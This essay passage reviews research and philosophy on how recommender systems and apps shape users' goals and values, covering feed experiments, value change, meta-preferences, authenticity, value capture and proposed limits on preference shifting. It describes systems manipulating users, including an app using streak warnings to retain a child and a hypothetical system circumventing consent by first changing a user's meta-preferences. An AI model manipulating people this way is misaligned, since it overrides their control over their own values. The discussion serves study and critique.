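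In a sample of 200,000 users, those in the chosen group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night that week than other users. Eight weeks after the campaign, their night use was still 3.6% higher. Their feeds also had slightly more videos about games, anime and sports and fewer about books, cars and farming. Luo and colleagues think the platform's estimates of how much some users liked celebrity videos had been too low, and that those users' response to the reminders corrected them. On this view, the system detected a preference that the users already had.

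The lasting change in the feeds is good evidence that the system learned something from the campaign, but the users may have changed too. They also watched a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category. Better choices of video could explain this, but so could a growing habit of watching at night. The changes to the feeds also seem too small to have kept people up. Games had the largest relative increase, and their share rose by only about 0.15 percentage points. The researchers measured viewing time but didn't ask users what they wanted, so some of those who watched until 3 a.m. may have wanted to be asleep.

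Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) asked people for their views in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of the social network X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The main analysis included 4,965 people, who used their assigned feed for about seven weeks.

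People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. The switch had no detectable effect on which party they identified with. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and the researchers did not examine what it had predicted about each user, so they may have measured ordinary persuasion rather than predictions that came true. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the people who changed their views were an unusual group.

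Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they still saw those activists' posts in the chronological feed because they kept following them. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram tested only the switch from the algorithm to a chronological feed, and found no effect on users' political attitudes. The algorithm's earlier guesses may have kept affecting X's users after it was switched off, as with the student whose friends and family have already planned around a career in teaching.

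## When shaping a goal by attributing it is acceptable, and how systems could limit it

X's algorithm changed some people's political positions without their asking, which many would resent. But people are often grateful to a teacher who changed what they wanted, even though they may not have asked for that either.

Suppose a teacher starts treating a shy ten-year-old as curious. He tells her, "You want to know how things work", lends her a book about volcanoes and waits patiently when she hesitates over a question. Or suppose a learning app greets her with "You love finding things out!" and offers her another quiz, because its designers have noticed that children who see this message come back more often. In either case, a year later she really does love finding things out.

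It is hard to say what the app did wrong. Like the app, the teacher didn't ask the girl's permission or know that what he said was true. His motives seem better, but some teachers encourage pupils mainly to raise the school's exam results, and a company can make money from an app that is good for children. Motives matter partly because they affect what happens next. If the girl starts spending her evenings building a radio with her grandfather, the teacher has got what he hoped for, but the app's designers have lost a user, and the app may warn her that she is about to lose her 50-day streak.

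### Ammann's argument about value change

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts, argues that designers of AI systems have to distinguish acceptable changes in people's values from unacceptable ones:

1. People's values are malleable.
2. Some changes of value are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can affect how people's values change, and will become better at it.
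4. So designers must make sure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

Ammann uses "value" for anything from loving jazz to being a pacifist, so the argument also applies to goals such as becoming a teacher.

Someone could reject the first premise by claiming that children already have their adult values in a latent form. Ammann gives the example of a child who hates violence. The child might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. If both were possible, the child's early feeling did not determine which value would develop.

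Another objection is that only people's means change, while their ultimate ends stay the same. Someone who comes to love poetry may just have found a new source of pleasure. Ammann replies that we can always explain away a change by inventing a deeper value, so inventing one explains very little. The argument may not need this reply, because a student who wants worthwhile work and switches from nursing to teaching still has a new goal, and it matters who steered them towards it.

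For the second premise, Ammann compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that his friend hears something valuable in it, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste can't be what is wrong in Elsa's case. Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far a person directs the change, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows them many videos about it. Ammann considers this case ambiguous because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out to appreciate jazz, and the company running the system had its own reasons for showing the videos.

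The shy girl is a difficult case for this test. She can delete the app in seconds, but she has to go to school. If legitimacy depended on the freedom to leave, the app's influence would be more legitimate than the teacher's. But she can control the teacher's influence in another way, by telling him that volcanoes bore her, and he will try something else or leave her alone. Some apps could respond the same way, and some teachers would not. Ammann offers the test only as a starting point and wants to try it on cases from parenting and education, where children often have little say in how adults shape them.

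A reader of the posts suggested that a change can be acceptable even if nobody can interrupt it, as when someone has to cross a hanging bridge without stopping halfway. A person with a drinking problem might similarly choose a clinic that locks its doors for a month. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but thinks giving up legitimacy would risk much worse changes.

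### When preventing a change does harm

Ammann argues against designing AI systems to leave people's goals as they are, because people also have an interest in being able to change. We would object to a society that systematically kept people from trying things that might change what they value. Ammann also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should keep some room to change their minds.

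A system can keep a person from developing new goals without arguing for anything. In one of Ammann's examples, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby, and it chooses something that fits the values he already has. He will probably like it, but he may miss something he would have come to love. Similarly, if a system inferred that the tutoring student wanted to teach when they were fifteen, and recommended only teaching courses from then on, it might keep them from discovering geology at nineteen.

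*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and counts being unable to reset one's goals as a way of losing control. So a student who gets every teaching job they apply for could still have lost some control over their life if they can't reconsider the goal of teaching.

Missed opportunities are not always harmful. A bookshop with no jazz section does little damage if there is another shop nearby. The worry is greater when one system chooses most of what a person sees, because it can narrow their interests without anyone noticing what is missing.

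### Asking what people want to want

Designers could also ask whether a person would welcome the change. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish meta-preferences, which are about which preferences to have, from preference-change preferences, which are about how one's preferences may change. For example, someone might want to enjoy exercise (a meta-preference) but not want an app to shame them into it (a preference-change preference).

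Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recipe app that gradually led him to like them would be helping him. The same app might annoy someone who is happy to dislike mushrooms, even if it changed both people's tastes in the same way. Ashton and Franklin conclude that we can't determine whether a change was welcome by measuring what caused it.

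The shy girl may have no opinion about whether she should be curious, or she may prefer to go unnoticed. Meta-preferences can also come from other people. A girl whose family thinks ambition is unbecoming might want to be an engineer and wish she didn't. A system that always followed her meta-preference would help her stop wanting it. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but this girl's preferences may both be strong.

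Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could get around the test by changing the meta-preference first. It could tell the shy girl "You've always wanted to be someone who loves learning" and, once she agreed, make her love quizzes with her approval. They do not know how easy this would be.

It also matters when we ask. After a year in the cult, Elsa may be delighted that she loves jazz. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* raises the same problem about becoming a parent. People who expect parenthood to change their values have to decide whether to judge by their present values or their future ones. Neither choice is safe, as with the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. Judging by the earlier values could rule out the teacher's encouragement, and judging by the later ones could excuse the cult.

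### Authenticity

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) asks whether recommender systems help people to be authentic. Authenticity requires people to understand which desires they endorse on reflection and to act on them. For example, a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but deep down wants to paint is less authentic than she could be.

Brown thinks recommenders often work against the desires people endorse, because they learn mainly from behaviour. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it or looked up because their spouse was talking to them. But recommendations can also help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". In Brown's view, the recommendations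 led her to ask whether she was bisexual, and she answered that question herself rather than simply accepting what the algorithm suggested.

People can also read too much into recommendations. In an invented example, Farah, a progressive Muslim, keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She treats the posts as an attribution, decides that she must be behaving like a conservative, and limits contact with her conservative relatives to prove the attribution wrong. But the system may have selected the posts because of her neighbourhood, without anyone having concluded anything about her beliefs.

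Authenticity helps us judge how someone's life is going, but not whether an influence was acceptable. Years after leaving the cult, Elsa might still love jazz wholeheartedly and know exactly how she came to love it, but the cult would still have wronged her. A company can also help someone become more authentic without trying to, as when House benefited from recommendations that were probably meant to keep her watching.

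### Value capture

An influence can leave people worse off even if they agree to it. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative's European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen suspects they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

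Nguyen calls this value capture. A person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets it take over their decisions without adapting it to their own life. According to research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder that Nguyen cites, the law school rankings in the American magazine *US News and World Report* had this effect on many students. Before the rankings began, choosing a school often made students think about what they wanted from a legal career, but afterwards most seemed to want to get into the highest-ranked school they could.

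Nguyen blames the harm on metrics that institutions design to compare large numbers of people, because a metric that everyone shares can't suit each person. Nguyen doesn't blame a lack of consent, since people often buy a Fitbit because they hope it will motivate them. People do better if they can adjust a goal when it makes them bored or miserable. For example, Nguyen was unhappy trying to climb harder and harder rock faces, but flourished after deciding to look for interesting climbs and do them gracefully.

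This helps explain why the teacher's approach is better than the app's. He lets the shy girl work out what being curious means for her, and may be pleased if she ends up loving something he finds dull. The app counts quizzes, so she may start out wanting to understand volcanoes and end up answering easy questions at bedtime to protect her streak. She might still say she loves learning. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the metric controls what a person does while their description of their values stays the same.

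Surveys could easily miss this, because someone whose values have been captured may feel that the goal is entirely theirs.

Taking on a ready-made goal can also be good for people. Someone recovering from alcoholism may count the days since their last drink. They did not design this crude measure, and it may help because they don't reconsider it on a bad evening. Nguyen accepts that value capture is sometimes worth its drawbacks. An influence can also be unacceptable without value capture. For example, a swindler could help someone develop a rich, personal love of wine in order to sell them fake bottles.

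### What designers could do

To make an app more like the teacher, designers need to let people reject an attribution and decide for themselves what a goal means. *Performative Paternalism* considers four strategies for preventing illegitimate influence on values and argues that none is enough alone. One of the more ambitious proposals, from *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), is to limit how far a system may move people's preferences. The table shows how that proposal and four others might work for the tutoring student.

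| Option | What the system would do | Proposal or test |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before inferring | Ask about the student's plans, and whether they would welcome a change | Ashton and Franklin propose asking for consent, but did not test it |
| Keep several hypotheses open | Treat tutoring as a possible sign of several different goals | Kanwal and Tran propose a related rule, but did not test it |
| Show the inference | Say "We think you want to teach" and let the student correct it | Ashton and Franklin propose this, but did not test it; experiments on labels and altered answers give indirect evidence |
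| Let the user word the goal | Ask questions, but leave the writing to the student | Researchers have tested this in randomised experiments, with follow-ups of up to two weeks |
| Cap the change | Limit how far the student's preferences may move | Kanwal and Tran propose this mathematically, but did not test it |

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should predict how an item would change someone's preferences and ask whether that person is comfortable with the change. They compare this to film classifications, which warn people what a film contains. But the recommender would have to predict an item's effect on a particular person, whereas someone classifying a film only has to watch it.

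Asking people what they want can also change their answer. Kanwal and Tran point out that people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. In Brown's example, the lawyer may start wanting to paint only after a colleague asks if she always saw herself as a lawyer. "What would you like to do after school?" is probably safer than "Do you want to teach?", but it still suggests that a fifteen-year-old ought to have a plan.

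Many people also ignore the controls that platforms offer, though they may take more interest in effective ones. Brown describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their own screen time that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This is good evidence that people will restrict a system when they have the means, but the limits covered only how long they used their phones, not how their phones might change their goals.

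A system can limit how much it shapes a person's goals by acting on several hypotheses about them, not only the most likely one. Suppose a system thinks there is a 50% chance that the student tutors because they want to teach, a 30% chance that they want company and a 20% chance that they want money. If it recommends only videos about teaching, the student's clicks can't show whether the student would have preferred other videos. Recommending a mixture gives the system better evidence and the student more choice. Kanwal and Tran similarly propose that the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should protect that person's ability to shape their own future.

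However, encouraging someone often means taking a chance on one hypothesis about them. A teacher who told the shy girl "You may be curious, or you may not" would not help her much. A student who has firmly decided to teach may also get tired of seeing nursing courses. The student's real reason for tutoring may be one the system has not considered.

**Showing the inference.** Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that infers someone likes 1970s musicals should tell that person and ask whether the inference is right. If the person says no, it should treat the musicals they watched as an anomaly. Brown also suggests that systems explain what "similar" means when they tell someone that "similar users" liked something. Farah might have kept seeing her relatives if she had known that "similar" meant living in the same part of London.

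But "We think you want to teach" is itself an attribution, and it may be more convincing than an adult's remark because it seems to come from data. In the advertising experiments by Summers and colleagues, the ad worked as a label because people were told about the supposed inference about them.

Letting people correct the system should help, but not everyone will do so. People in the Lund political experiments could correct false answers but still accepted about half of them. In Swann and Hill's experiment, the chance to reply did protect people from a false label, but those people already had a clear view of how dominant they were. A fifteen-year-old with no career in mind has less basis for rejecting a goal the system wrongly attributes to them.

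A system could reduce the risk by reporting what the student did without naming a goal, as in "You watched four videos about teaching this week." If the FIAT hypothesis is right, the student may still read a goal into this, but will be freer to decide which one. Researchers could randomly assign students to see this message, "We think you want to teach" or no message, and compare their plans a year later.

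**Letting the user word the goal** is the option with the best evidence, since people in the study by Chi and colleagues were more committed to goals they had written themselves. But neither that study nor the chatbot experiments by Schimpf and others tested whether a system had already influenced what people wanted. A student who has watched recommended videos about classrooms for a month may write "I want to be a teacher" without help and feel that the idea was entirely their own.

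**Capping the change.** Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, meaning some other way things could have gone. If *d* measures how far apart two sets of preferences are, their limits are:

gap at time *t* = *d*(expected preferences with the system, expected preferences with the baseline)

gap at every time *t* ≤ δ

sum of the gaps over time ≤ B

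Here δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time, and B is the total gap allowed over the whole period. Much depends on the baseline from which the gap is measured. Suppose the student's wish to teach has a strength of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ is 0.10. If nobody intervened, it would stay at 0.20, but an encouraging human tutor would raise it to 0.40.

| Baseline | Gap if the system raises the goal to 0.35 | Gap if the system leaves it at 0.20 |
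|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes (0.20) | 0.15, too large | 0, allowed |
| A human tutor encourages the student (0.40) | 0.05, allowed | 0.20, too large |

If the tutor is the baseline, the cap would forbid the system to leave the student alone. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some settings and a human tutor for education. They acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline for people who already have an addiction. Carroll and colleagues had earlier proposed using the changes that random recommendations would cause as the baseline. Ashton and Franklin object that this ignores whether the user wants to change, and a month of random videos would influence people too.

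The formulas also have odd consequences. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit δ to control how fast preferences change, but it restricts only the size of the gap, so a system could use its whole allowance in a single step. The budget counts a lasting gap again at every step. A gap of 0.05 that lasts 100 weeks uses 5 units, while a gap of 0.10 that disappears after 10 weeks uses only 1. A teacher whose pupil stays curious for years could therefore use more of the budget than an advertiser whose influence soon fades. Because the formula compares averages, a system equally likely to make the student much keener on teaching or much less keen could appear to have no influence.

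The gap would also be hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a particular student would have wanted under the baseline. Even with perfect measurement, a cap would limit only how much people change. Daniel and Elsa both went from not caring for jazz to loving it, so a cap loose enough to allow Daniel's change would also allow Elsa's.
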